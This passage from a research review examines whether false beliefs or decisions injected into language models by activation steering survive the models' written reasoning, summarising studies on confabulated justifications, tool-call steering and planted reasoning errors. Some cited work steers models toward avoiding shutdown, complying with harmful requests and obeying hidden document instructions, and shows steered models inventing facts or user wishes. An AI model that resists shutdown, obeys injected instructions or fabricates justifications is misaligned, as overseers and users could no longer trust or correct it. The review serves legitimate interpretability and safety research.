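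This equation is an approximation. It tracks a single quantity in one layer and leaves out both the cache and the meaning of the words already written, so it can't easily explain how steering one token decides the format of an answer hundreds of tokens later. For a belief, it probably describes the part of the effect that fades, which adds to the effect of whatever the model has already written.

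Steering only some of the tokens can keep most of the effect. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) tested this by steering a random selection of tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens gave over 95% of the reduction in toxic language that came from steering them all. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of tokens gave over 75% of the full gain. The best steering strength rose as the number of steered tokens fell.

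For fear, random steering at the 50% setting also had about twice the effect of steering a 32-token window at the start. But at that setting, a coin flip decided whether to steer the window at all, so about half of the texts in the window condition got no steering. That could account for the whole difference, so the result isn't clear evidence that spreading steering over the whole text works better.

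### Would a false fact last as long as a refusal?

Once a refusal has begun, each sentence makes the next one more likely, and the model is unlikely to return to the recipe. Tone works similarly. A belief about Australia's capital is reinforced this way only if the model writes it down and then uses what it wrote. If the Melbourne answer begins "The capital is Sydney, about 710 km away", the rest is a comparison of two numbers, so steering one token at the right point could determine the answer.

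The result for plain answers shows that the effect of early steering can also last through a good deal of unrelated text. However, solving an equation gives the model no new reason to put its answer in a box, whereas reasoning about Canberra can bring back the original belief. To find the distance, the model may recall the parliament, the road from Melbourne or the fact that Sydney is the largest city, and any of these can trigger the change. If each such step had a 5% chance of doing so, and the model never returned to Sydney afterwards, the steered belief would survive ten steps about 60% of the time and twenty steps about 36% of the time. The chances are not really independent, since each mention of Sydney should make the next one more likely, but a longer answer does give the model more opportunities to revert.

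For the same reason, the advantage of Prefix Steering could become a weakness. Short prefixes score well on MMLU-Pro because the model can still use what it knows once the steering stops. That is the aim when steering for safety or politeness, but when the injected belief is false, the model's knowledge includes the correct answer. Zhu and Zhu also chose each strength so that the model kept at least 80% of its MMLU-Pro score, which favours settings that leave its knowledge usable. So steering one token may often be enough for the model to first state a false fact, but not necessarily for it to use that fact later.

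The finding on timing should carry over better. Steering just before the model names the capital is likely to work better than steering at the end of the prompt, because it acts directly on that word. But a long answer may name the capital many times, or rely on it without naming it, and the experimenter cannot know all of these places in advance. Steering every token covers them but risks collapse. Even then, the tense experiments suggest that constant steering often fails to override contrary information, although that information was in the prompt rather than in the model's memory.

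The steering schedule also affects what we can infer when the model reverts to its original answer. If it returns to Canberra after only one token was steered, the effect may have faded without the model detecting any conflict. If it returns while the vector is still acting on every token, fading can't be the explanation, and something in the text or in the model's own processing has outweighed the steering.

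## Does written reasoning correct a steered belief or argue for it?

A model that reasons before it answers may notice a false belief, because every true fact it writes becomes part of its input, or it may defend the belief by inventing facts that fit. Cox and colleagues come closest to showing which happens. They steered instruction-tuned models toward wrong answers at every token the models wrote, then had another model check the reasoning behind those answers. However, the steering vector targeted the answer to a yes/no question rather than a fact such as the name of Australia's capital.

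### Reading the answer in advance

The models were two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). Each did four tasks. In Anachronisms, the model judged whether a sentence mixes things from different eras, such as one about a man shouting into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. In Logical Deduction, it was given the order of three objects and judged whether a statement about them was plausible. In Social Chemistry, it judged whether an action was appropriate, and in Sports Understanding, whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible. Each prompt included four worked examples with short reasoning. The researchers shuffled which answer was (A) and which was (B), so a probe could not succeed by learning the letter.

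For each task, they built a difference-of-means probe at the last token before the reasoning. They used 500 questions, grouped by whether the model went on to answer "yes" or "no", and tested the probe on 500 others. The probe's score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random question the model answered "yes" above a random question the model answered "no".

The probes' AUC was at least 0.98 for every model on Anachronisms and Social Chemistry. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on Sports Understanding and was lowest on Logical Deduction, where the weakest probe scored 0.69, meaning it ranked about three in ten pairs incorrectly.

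Cox and colleagues attribute the low probe scores on Logical Deduction to the models working out the answer while they write. Gemma 2 9B got 65% of these questions right when it answered straight away and 90% when it reasoned first, whereas reasoning made almost no difference to its accuracy on Anachronisms. But the explanation doesn't fit Gemma 2 2B, which had the lowest probe score on Logical Deduction and got 62% right with or without reasoning. That is little better than a coin toss, so the model is probably guessing on many questions, and a probe can't detect a guess that the model hasn't made yet.

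### Pushing the answer the other way

A probe can predict an answer from information that the model never uses. To test whether the direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the residual stream at every token after the prompt, in the layer where the probe had scored best. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed "yes" answers toward "no" and "no" answers toward "yes", so every flip produced a wrong answer. They increased the strength in steps of 2, up to 20.

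The random-direction control used a new random vector for each of 50 test questions, at right angles to the steering vector. Some of these were questions the model had originally got wrong. Its answers to those are probably easier to change, so the control may have flipped more answers than a strictly matched one would have. That would make it slightly harder for the probe direction to outperform the control.

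The probe direction flipped more answers than the control in all twenty pairings of model and task, by a wide margin in most. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that it flipped the answer in more than half of cases. Damage to the model alone would not explain a flip rate well above 50%, because guessing flips only about half of the answers. If the control's random push reduces the model to guessing on a fifth of the questions, about 10% of its answers flip, and the rate climbs toward 50% as the guessing spreads to the rest. Even a broken model that always chose (A) would flip about half, because the order of the options is random.

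The gap was widest for the largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probe directions weren't especially powerful there. The random vectors were especially weak, so the larger models seem better at ignoring an arbitrary push. (On the one reasoning model that they tried, the probe direction did hardly better than the control.)

Stronger steering also caused more responses to end without a readable answer, and most sweeps through increasing strengths stopped early for this reason. The researchers left out any setting with fewer than 20 readable answers.

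### How the models justified a wrong answer

When steering flips a model's answer, the reasoning before it can contain false statements, draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, or do both. Cox and colleagues sampled up to 50 flipped answers for each combination of model, task and steering strength. They gave GPT-5-mini the question, the correct answer and the model's full response, and had it label each response by whether the reasoning contained any false statement and whether the conclusion would follow if all the statements were true.

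To check the judge, they had it label 200 of the responses again.

| Label | Premises | Conclusion | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | at least one false | follows | 47 | 41 |
| Non-entailment | all true | does not follow | 40 | 35 |
| Hallucination | at least one false | does not follow | 108 | 122 |
| Sound reasoning | all true | follows | 5 | 2 |

True premises and a valid step can't produce a wrong answer, so the few cases in the last row are mistakes by the judge. When the judge labeled the responses twice, it gave 81.5% of them the same label, and most of the changes were from confabulation or non-entailment to hallucination. This measures the judge's consistency, which is a weaker test than agreement with human readers.

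More than half of the sample was hallucination. Its share generally grew with the steering strength and was highest on Logical Deduction. Some of the hallucinated reasoning was nearly incoherent. At a strength of 12, Qwen 2.5 3B defended "wishing that you were disabled" as appropriate and used the non-word "choyevness". Because flipped answers often came with reasoning that had broken down, only the other two outcomes can show how a coherent model deals with a false answer.

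### Messi and the limes

In the clearest confabulation, the model calls the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player. The question, from Sports Understanding, is whether a sentence describing Messi doing something from basketball is plausible. Without steering, the model states a true premise and correctly answers that the sentence is implausible. With the vector pushing toward "yes" at a strength of 8, the model states the false premise before the answer it supports, so steering changes the reasoning as well as the answer.

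It is less clear that the model came to believe something false about Messi. Perhaps the vector happened to disturb what the model recalls about him, and the model then reasoned honestly from a bad memory. That explanation would be more natural if the vector had pushed toward "implausible", because almost any false denial makes a sentence implausible. Making a wrong sentence plausible requires a specific falsehood linking this athlete to this action, which a random disturbance would rarely produce.

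The worked examples in the prompt may have made it easier for the model to produce the false premise that Messi plays basketball. They gave the model a template for its reasoning, and the question already contained a basketball term. When the model reached the word for Messi's sport, a push toward "plausible" only had to favour basketball. On this account, the push toward the answer produces the false premise without any deliberate plan to deceive. A follow-up would be to ask the steered model which team Messi plays for.

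The steering vectors fit this account. Cox and colleagues identified the words whose probability each vector raises most. Many were noise, but some were general verdicts such as "impossible", "incompatible" and "unacceptable". So the steering seems to have pushed the model toward a broad judgement about the case, and the model then supplied the details.

The confabulation label also covers weaker cases than the Messi example. At a steering strength of only 2, Qwen 2.5 1.5B called "telling on people" appropriate because it is whistleblowing, which is more a generous description than an invented fact. On a question about golfers, the same model wrote in one sentence that Mel finished above Ada and that Ada therefore finished above Mel. This is a logical error, and it would be odd to call it a belief.

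In one example, the prompt states that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and asks whether "Limes is the cheapest" is plausible. Gemma 2 2B, steered toward "no" at a strength of 12, repeats that limes are the cheapest and that papayas cost more, then answers that the statement is implausible. In another, Qwen 2.5 1.5B correctly concludes that a sports car is older than a wagon, then accepts that the sports car is the newest vehicle in the show.

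Cox and colleagues argue from cases like these that steering can affect the answer without going through the written reasoning. If it worked only through the text, the text should have changed to support the new answer. The lime case is harder to interpret as evidence of whether beliefs persist. The model wrote the truth one sentence before its answer and still gave the steered answer. But its reasoning didn't rely on anything false, so the steering's effect lasted to the end, while a false belief about limes, as far as anyone can tell from the text, did not.

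On the Melbourne question, a vector of this kind could likewise make the model answer "the capital" even if the model never treated Sydney as the capital. The model could invent a distance that supports the answer, or state the correct distance and give the same answer anyway.

Models produce both patterns without any steering vector. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested models with prompts that attributed a wrong answer to an authority or a majority. Among cases where models gave in on factual questions, the paper reports correct reasoning with a switched answer in 34.8% and flawed reasoning in 62.8%.

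### Taking the reasoning away, or swapping it

If a model settles its answer before it reasons, it should not need the reasoning to reach that answer. Cox and colleagues tested this without steering, on 50 correct responses for each model and task. In the removal test, they swapped the reasoning for an ellipsis followed by "So the best answer is:" and let the model finish. In the replacement test, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the model's reasoning, such as adding a negation, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

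| Task | Answers changed by removal | Answers changed by replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical Deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social Chemistry | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports Understanding | 10–52% | 16–54% |

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 settings. Both exceptions were on Sports Understanding, where it changed 52% of answers for Gemma 2 9B and 32% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Replacing the reasoning with a misleading version usually changed more answers. On Anachronisms, the models hardly needed their reasoning but still followed the misleading version more often than not. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer early but that contrary reasoning in the text can override it.

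The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but the first half is less certain because the removal test can't show when the model formed its answer. After the ellipsis, the model can still read the whole question and runs again for each new token, so it can work out an easy answer at "So the best answer is:" as well as at the colon before the reasoning. Results on Logical Deduction suggest that something like this happens. For Qwen 2.5 3B, removing the reasoning on that task changed none of the 50 answers, yet the probe at the colon had an AUC of only 0.69. If the answer had been fixed at the colon in a form the probe could detect, the AUC should have been much higher. The removal test also starts from answers that were already correct and keeps the worked examples with their reasoning, which Cox and colleagues think makes it easier than answering with no reasoning at all.

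An early answer can also persist when no one edits the text. When Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, at least 85% of the answers in every condition recommended walking, even after long reasoning. However, nine of the ten correct answers came after long reasoning.

If contrary text can override the model's original answer, as the replacement result suggests, then true sentences about Canberra should also be able to override a steered answer. In the lime example they didn't. This may be because Cox and colleagues added their vector again at every token, including the ones where the model wrote its conclusion, whereas nothing renews an unsteered early answer.

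### A push on the answer

The main limit of the steering experiment is that the vector was still active when the model chose between "Yes" and "No", and between (A) and (B). It could therefore favour the steered answer directly, whatever the reasoning had established. Some of the flips may show only that a vector can decide the next word, as in Marks and Tegmark's tests on single words, and not that a false belief lasted through the reasoning.

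One way to separate the two would be to steer the reasoning tokens but not the final answer. The model should then get the lime case right, because it would read its own correct premises with no steering to counteract them. The Messi case is harder to predict, because the false premise would still be in the text but the unsteered model also knows which sport Messi plays. The replacement test offers a rough forecast, since it also makes an unsteered model answer after misleading reasoning. On Sports Understanding, the model answered wrongly in 16 to 54% of cases. If steered reasoning is about as persuasive as GPT-5's edits, many of the confabulated flips would disappear when the answer is unsteered.

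Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, ran nearly this experiment, but steered emotions instead of answers. They gave Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before answering, choices between a sure sum and a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. Without steering, the model gambled almost exactly when the gamble had the higher average payoff. Steering with a fear vector made it more cautious. The main experiments steered every token the model wrote, and a follow-up steered only the reasoning. At the one, fairly high strength they compared, both methods shifted the model's choices in broadly similar ways in several of the tests, so much of the effect must have been in place before the answer began.

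Their comparison of models with reasoning switched on and off supports the same conclusion. When models judged how much blame someone deserved for causing harm, steering toward anger tended to make them harsher if they reasoned first. Without reasoning, the shift was smaller in some models and vanished or reversed in others. Here the written reasoning helped the steering influence the judgment instead of correcting for it.

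A steered emotion survives reasoning more easily than a false fact. Nothing the model knows about a gamble contradicts being afraid of it, so reasoning gives it no chance to correct the fear, whereas a model that reasons about Messi or Canberra may well recall a fact that contradicts the steered belief. The experiment also keeps the steered tokens' activations in the cache, so we can't tell whether the fear affected the answer through the written reasoning or through those activations. Replaying the same text in an unsteered model would settle this.

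There is even less evidence on whether reasoning corrects a false answer, because Cox and colleagues had the judge classify only the runs in which the answer flipped. If a steered model wrote that Messi plays basketball, caught the mistake in the next sentence and answered "implausible", that would be a clear case of reversion. The experiment would instead count it as a failure of steering, together with the runs in which the vector had no effect. The reasoning was also only a few sentences long in the printed examples, which left the model little room to correct itself.

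## Are reasoning models better at undoing a steered belief?

A reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers, and it often rechecks its own steps, so it has many more chances than an instruction-tuned model to notice that a steered answer is wrong. The longer text also gives the steering vector more tokens to act on. In experiments, one reasoning model hardly responded to steering, while another, at the highest steering strength, changed its decisions up to 2.7 times as often when it reasoned first.

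### A model that steering hardly moved

Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with the same tasks, probes and steering schedule. Steering along the probe direction changed few answers on any task, and hardly more than the random-direction control.

On three of the four tasks, the probe was much worse at predicting GPT-OSS's answers than the instruction-tuned models' answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model works out most of its answer while it reasons, so there is little for the probe to detect or steering to change at the start. On the fourth task, Anachronisms, the probe's AUC was above 0.9, but steering still failed. Here they speculate that reinforcement learning makes the final answer depend more on the reasoning tokens and less on the early leaning that the probe detects.

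That can't be the whole explanation, because the vector was also applied during the reasoning. If the answer depends on what the model writes, a vector that changed the writing should also have changed the answer, as it did when an instruction-tuned model called Messi a basketball player. So the vector probably had little influence on what GPT-OSS wrote, and it isn't clear why.

The low flip rate isn't evidence of reversion either, because the rate would also be low if the vector had never affected the model.

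Cox and colleagues still expect reasoning models to commit to answers early. With limited computing time, a model that is already confident gains little by deriving the answer again, and if its reasoning goes wrong, it may do better to return to its first answer. This tendency could preserve a false belief if steering has replaced the model's first answer, or restore the original belief if steering has only disturbed the reasoning.

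### Steering the decision to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, steered two smaller reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Zhipu AI's GLM-Z1-9B, and often changed their behaviour. The steering targeted the models' decision whether to call a tool, a piece of software, such as a weather lookup, that a model uses by writing a structured request.

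The experiments used two tests. When2Call gives the model a request and a list of tools, and the right response may be to call one, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. The other test, which draws on the BFCL benchmark, mixes simple requests that an available tool can handle with requests that none can.

A probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four pairings of model and test, and above 0.9 in the fourth. Probe accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end. The probe's predictions before the reasoning and at its end matched more than 80% of the time.

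The steering vector was the difference in mean activation between runs that ended in a tool call and runs that didn't, measured at the last token before the reasoning. It was added while the model processed the prompt and at every token the model wrote. Each condition used 100 new questions on which the unsteered model had made the opposite decision to the one being steered toward. The steering strengths were 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM on BFCL, where they were 10, 20 and 30 because activations at the chosen layer were much larger. The table gives flip rates.

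| Model and test | Push | Low strength | Middle | High | High, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | into tool calls | 16% | 38% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | out of tool calls | 10% | 26% | 49% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | into tool calls | 11% | 32% | 53% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | out of tool calls | 6% | 12% | 26% | 20% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | into tool calls | 3% | 13% | 21% | not available |
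| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | out of tool calls | 10% | 9% | 11% | not available |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | into tool calls | 29% | 52% | 79% | not available |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | out of tool calls | 9% | 27% | 58% | not available |

As a control, they steered with a vector of similar length from an unrelated choice, between "true" and "false" on a set of logic puzzles. It flipped no decisions in any model or test, which is strong evidence that the effect depends on the vector's direction. However, Cox and colleagues used a stronger control, a new random vector for each question, and their random vectors did flip some answers.

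The steering vector was still active at the token where the model chose between a tool call and a plain reply. As with the instruction-tuned models, some flips may therefore come from the vector directly influencing that choice.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also used steering to change tool decisions, in this case to correct mistakes. The researchers had a second probe for whether the model judged a tool necessary, but they did not steer along it because no output directly reveals that judgement. Both experiments therefore steered an action, without testing whether the model came to believe that the request needed a tool.

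### Thinking on and thinking off

Qwen3-4B can answer with or without a chain of thought, so the two modes can be compared directly. At the top steering strength, the flip rate was higher with thinking on in all four conditions, though it should have been lower if reasoning corrected steered decisions. In the When2Call test, steering the model toward tool calls worked in 62% of cases with thinking and 29% without.

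The gap between results with and without thinking grew with steering strength. At the lowest setting, steering into tool calls worked about equally often with and without thinking (16% against 14% on When2Call, and 11% against 9% on BFCL). For steering out of tool calls on BFCL, the gap was small (26% against 20%) and could be chance with 100 questions in each condition.

There are at least two possible reasons the vector had more effect with thinking on. A steered chain of thought contains hundreds of extra tokens, and the vector can tilt each of them. The tilted text then becomes part of the model's input, which pushes the model further the same way. Alternatively, the vector may simply fit runs with thinking better, because Esakkiraja and colleagues seem to have built it from those runs. They could separate the two explanations by building a second vector from runs without thinking and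 comparing again.

*TrustMI* (2026) reports that steering how far Qwen3.5-9B trusted its user changed the model's behaviour even when it wrote an unsteered chain of thought before acting. Reasoning did limit the side effects. At one setting, steering lowered the score on harmless tasks by 14.6 points without thinking (from 68.6% to 54.0%) and by only 5.0 points with it (from 73.7% to 68.7%). So reasoning may repair some of the general damage from steering while leaving the steered attitude in place.

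Influence through the prompt shows a similar pattern, although it is only an analogy to steering because it doesn't edit activations directly. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) measured how positive or negative accounts in the prompt shifted Qwen3-32B's decisions. Positive accounts raised the share of less cautious choices by 31 percentage points without thinking and 55 with it. Negative accounts lowered the share by 24 points without thinking and 30 with it, a difference that could be noise.

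### What the steered reasoning looked like

Steering usually made the reasoning longer. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B away from tool calls on When2Call, its average chain of thought grew from 537 to 741 tokens in cases where the decision flipped, and from 208 to 477 where it held. When attempts to steer it toward a tool call failed on the same test, the length barely changed, going from 158 tokens to 156.

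In their figures, the unsteered model had reasoned longer on the questions that flipped under steering than on those that didn't. This held in all eight combinations of model, test and direction, and the gap was usually wide, though tiny in one case. Longer reasoning probably means the decision was closer, so steering seems to have changed decisions that were already in some doubt.

To see how the models justified the change, Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare steered and unsteered responses at the highest steering strength. Each judge put the steered response into one of six categories. The judges agreed on 62% to 93% of pairs, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing. The table totals the flipped cases on which they agreed, across both steered models and both tests.

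| Change in the steered response | Pushed into a tool call | Pushed out of a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent argument for the new decision, no visible conflict | 1 | 23 |
| Invented facts, default values or user wishes | 108 | 4 |
| Admitted an obstacle, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| Much more hedging and re-evaluation | 0 | 29 |
| Wavered between the two decisions | 4 | 32 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

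The sixth category, no meaningful difference, does not appear because it applied to none of the flipped cases.

The two directions probably differ because a tool call needs specific inputs, which a model pushed into an unsuitable call has to make up, while declining needs only a doubt. In one example, a user says "play baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play songs. Under steering, it notes the mismatch in its reasoning, decides that the user must want the song anyway, and sets the volume to 100. In another example, a user wants a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and the unsteered model runs the search at once. The steered model writes nearly three times as much, questions whether the city needs a state after it, and asks for more information.

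By this report's definitions, the volume case is confabulation, and it closely resembles the Messi case. But it's hard to name a false belief the model holds about the world, because its reasoning correctly describes what the tool does and is wrong about what the user wants.

Among the 353 cases where the decision held and the judges agreed, they found no meaningful difference in 239, more hedging in 104, and wavering between decisions in only two. Most of the time, then, when a model resisted steering, the vector had never influenced its decision, so the model had nothing to undo.

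Some reversals are visible, however. In one case, a user asks for an application's name and version, which no tool provides. The steered model first writes that it needs the weather function, then goes through the list of tools, finds nothing suitable and declines. In another, the steered model considers asking which city in Quintana Roo a user means, then makes the same weather call as before, after three and a half times as much reasoning. Judges had to choose a single category for each case, so some of the 104 cases with more hedging may also be reversals.

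### Is GPT-OSS different, or was it the method?

GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small networks, whereas an ordinary transformer passes all tokens through the same one. Esakkiraja and colleagues ran their probes on GPT-OSS 20B but left it out of the steering tests because they thought its design needs a different steering technique. One possible reason is that adding a vector to the residual stream can also change which networks the router picks, causing side effects that wouldn't occur in an ordinary model. If so, Cox and colleagues' null result may partly reflect their method.

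Yet ordinary steering can work on this model. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tried it on six behaviours. For each one, they built a difference-of-means vector from final answers that did and didn't show the behaviour, and added it at every generated token.

Steering changed GPT-OSS's behaviour more than a method that leaves the activations alone, across three behaviours (preferring quick rewards, wanting to avoid shutdown and siding with the user in a dispute). The other method generates several candidate sentences at each step and keeps the one that a probe rates most likely to lead to the target behaviour. Even so, it could raise the share of responses siding with the user from 58.5% to 86.7%, or lower it to 43.2%.

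For the other three behaviours (seeking wealth, complying with harmful requests and obeying instructions hidden in a document), activation steering caused collapse, breaking nearly every response. This suggests that GPT-OSS may have only a narrow range of steering strengths that change its behaviour without breaking its text. But the search was coarse. Kortukov and colleagues scaled the vector to the typical length of an activation and tried multiples of 0.5, so even the smallest push was large. A multiple of 0.1 or 0.2 might have worked.

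A narrow range of usable steering strengths could also explain the earlier null result. Cox and colleagues left out the random-direction control at any strength where fewer than half of its responses had a readable answer. Some of their steering was therefore probably strong enough to damage the text, so they are unlikely to have steered too weakly. Strength does matter in general, since Qwen3-4B went from 16% to 62% on the same test from the lowest strength to the highest, but increasing it doesn't help if the text breaks down before the answer changes.

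Size alone doesn't make a reasoning model resistant to steering either. The responses of QwQ-32B, the largest reasoning model Kortukov and colleagues steered, usually shifted more under activation steering than under the rival method, though its responses about avoiding shutdown didn't shift at all. None of these experiments steered a leading commercial model, so they provide little evidence about the most capable systems.

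### When the model makes up its mind

If GPT-OSS settles on an answer late in its reasoning, a vector taken from before the reasoning may contain little information about that answer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) tested GPT-OSS 20B in a small text maze, where it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each turn, the model reasoned before choosing one of four moves. Before any reasoning, it gave the move it would finally choose an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 expected from random guessing. It typically settled on that move about halfway through its reasoning.

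They then steered the last 12 reasoning tokens toward a different move. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Replacing the whole state of those 12 tokens with the state from another decision made the model switch to that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Adding text had a much larger effect. When they added one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move, the model switched in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how sure it had been. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

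This fits the suggestion that GPT-OSS relies heavily on the written tokens. But the experiment steered only the last 12 tokens, too late for the model to write new reasons, so it doesn't test steering a whole chain of thought. By contrast, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered hundreds of tokens, giving the vector time to shape the argument. Okcu and colleagues also note that no direction is known to control this model's moves, so the result can't distinguish a poor vector from a resistant model.

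How early GPT-OSS computes its answer seems to depend on the task. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that its tool decisions were readable before the reasoning began, though these early readings agreed with the late ones less often than in the two models they steered. On Anachronisms, GPT-OSS also computed its answer early, but steering still failed.

The vector may also have captured the wrong thing. Kortukov and colleagues trained probes on final answers and found that they predicted behaviour poorly from early reasoning but better toward the end. So a model may represent a choice it is leaning toward differently from one it has made, and a direction taken before the reasoning might not represent the later choice. That would help explain the GPT-OSS result, but Qwen3-4B responded well to a direction taken at the same early point.

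### A decision is easier to tip than a fact

The other obvious difference is what the experimenters steered. Running a salon search without knowing the state is a judgement call, and a model can find reasons for either choice, but whether an iPhone belongs at Iwo Jima has one right answer, which the model knows. Cox and colleagues also steered the model only on questions it had answered correctly, so a longer chain of thought would probably give the right answer more support.

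Many decisions of reasoning models are unstable even without steering, so a weak steering vector should be enough to change them. Kortukov and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and found that between 23% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model and behaviour, gave more than one outcome. In one example, changing the first word of the reasoning from "Okay" to "Alright" lowered the chance of complying from 70% to 40%.

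Injected beliefs may also be hard to undo when they don't contradict anything the model learned in training. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) found that an injected belief about the user's request usually survived both reasoning and warnings in reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Still, steering can shift factual answers in larger models that reason in writing. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tested the instruction-tuned models Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The prompt asserted a false answer to a question the model could otherwise get right, such as the city where someone had worked, and the model reasoned before answering. The researchers found a point in the reasoning where the residual stream encoded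 the answer the model had not chosen. They then added that state back at regular intervals during the reasoning and stopped before the final answer, so the vector was not acting on the answer itself.

Steering toward the false answer shifted the balance between the two answers in that direction in 85.4% of cases for Gemma and 75.5% for Llama, against 50% by chance. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues counted any shift that way as a success, even if the true answer stayed well ahead. The prompt had also suggested the falsehood, so the vector was strengthening an idea already in the text, which would not be the case for an invented belief about Sydney.

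The difference between decisions and facts fits more of these results than the other explanations do, but no one has compared the two in the same reasoning model. Qwen3-4B would be a good model to start with because it has an ordinary architecture, its thinking can be switched off, and steering is known to affect its tool decisions. An experimenter could steer it on the Anachronisms questions with thinking on and off, and stop steering before the final answer. If the flip rate rose with thinking, as it did for tool calls, reasoning would be helping false answers survive. If it fell, the chains of thought would show whether the model had written the false answer first and then corrected it.

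## Do models recover from errors planted in their reasoning text?

After an experimenter switches steering off, only the cache and the written words can carry its effect, and the cache hardly mattered in Vitenko's replay. If that also holds for beliefs, a false claim about Sydney can last only because the model keeps reading and accepting its own sentences about Sydney. Researchers can test this without steering by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. They put an error in the prefilled reasoning, and the model can find it only through its ordinary processing of the text.

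Results range from nearly full recovery to almost none. Much of the difference seems to come from how much wrong text the model inherits.

### A whole wrong line of thought

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted long stretches of bad reasoning in models' thinking sections. They mainly tested five sizes of R1-Distill, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger reasoning model R1. The questions came from five benchmarks in maths, science and coding. Some planted thoughts were empty rambling, and others dealt with an unrelated question, a slightly altered version of the right question, or the right question but with mistakes that led to a wrong answer. The researchers left the thinking section open so the model could continue at any length and change course.

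The researchers first showed the thoughts to the models and asked whether each one was helpful. Most models easily identified rambling and unrelated thoughts, but all of them did badly at identifying thoughts with mistakes. When the researchers then planted the thoughts in the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell for every kind, by up to 92% of its original value. So a model that can recognise a bad line of thought when asked may still follow it.

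The altered questions are the closest match to a steered belief. In one example, the question asks for p(8), where p is a polynomial of degree 5, but the planted thought calculates p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3. The reasoning starts from a wrong premise but could be sound after that, just as a model that believed Sydney was Australia's capital could still compare distances correctly. Models recovered better from the first tenth of such a thought than from all of it. This isn't surprising, since the full thought ends with a final answer and little in it would prompt the model to keep reasoning.

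Yang and colleagues also read 60 answers in which the 70-billion-parameter model had received the first tenth of an unrelated thought. In 28 of the 30 failures, the model carried on with the unrelated problem. In 29 of the 30 failures, it had at least one "aha moment", where it stopped to re-examine its work, but it checked a step within the wrong problem and never checked whether it was solving the right one. Among the 30 successes, the model noticed the mix-up while thinking in 16, returned to the original question only in its final response in 9, and was right by luck in 5.

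Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for thoughts with mistakes and for full-length altered questions. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy in these cases.

### A single wrong step

A steered belief might instead enter as one false sentence in otherwise correct reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using only problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's own correct reasoning at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its length, changed the last step before the cut, and had the model continue from there eight times. One kind of change inserted an invented mathematical fact, for example that you can multiply any two-digit number by 9 by writing a 5 in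 front of it and subtracting 10.

In most cases, the models got at least five of the eight continuations right on nearly every problem. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and smaller models recovered less well. The timing effect could arise simply because the correct answer is often already in the text by 90% of the way through. The design also makes recovery easier because everything before the false fact is correct and provides evidence against it, whereas steering may have biased every sentence.

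Expressions of doubt like "wait" and "let me check" seemed to matter. Paraphrasing the correct reasoning removed many of them, and accuracy fell even though the content was the same. Models tended to recover from changes that prompted such phrases, but irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that errors near the start are harder for models to recover from. Most of the models had no reasoning training. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then introduced an error, such as a moved decimal point or "60% more than $5" in place of "60% of $5", and the first model finished the solution. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

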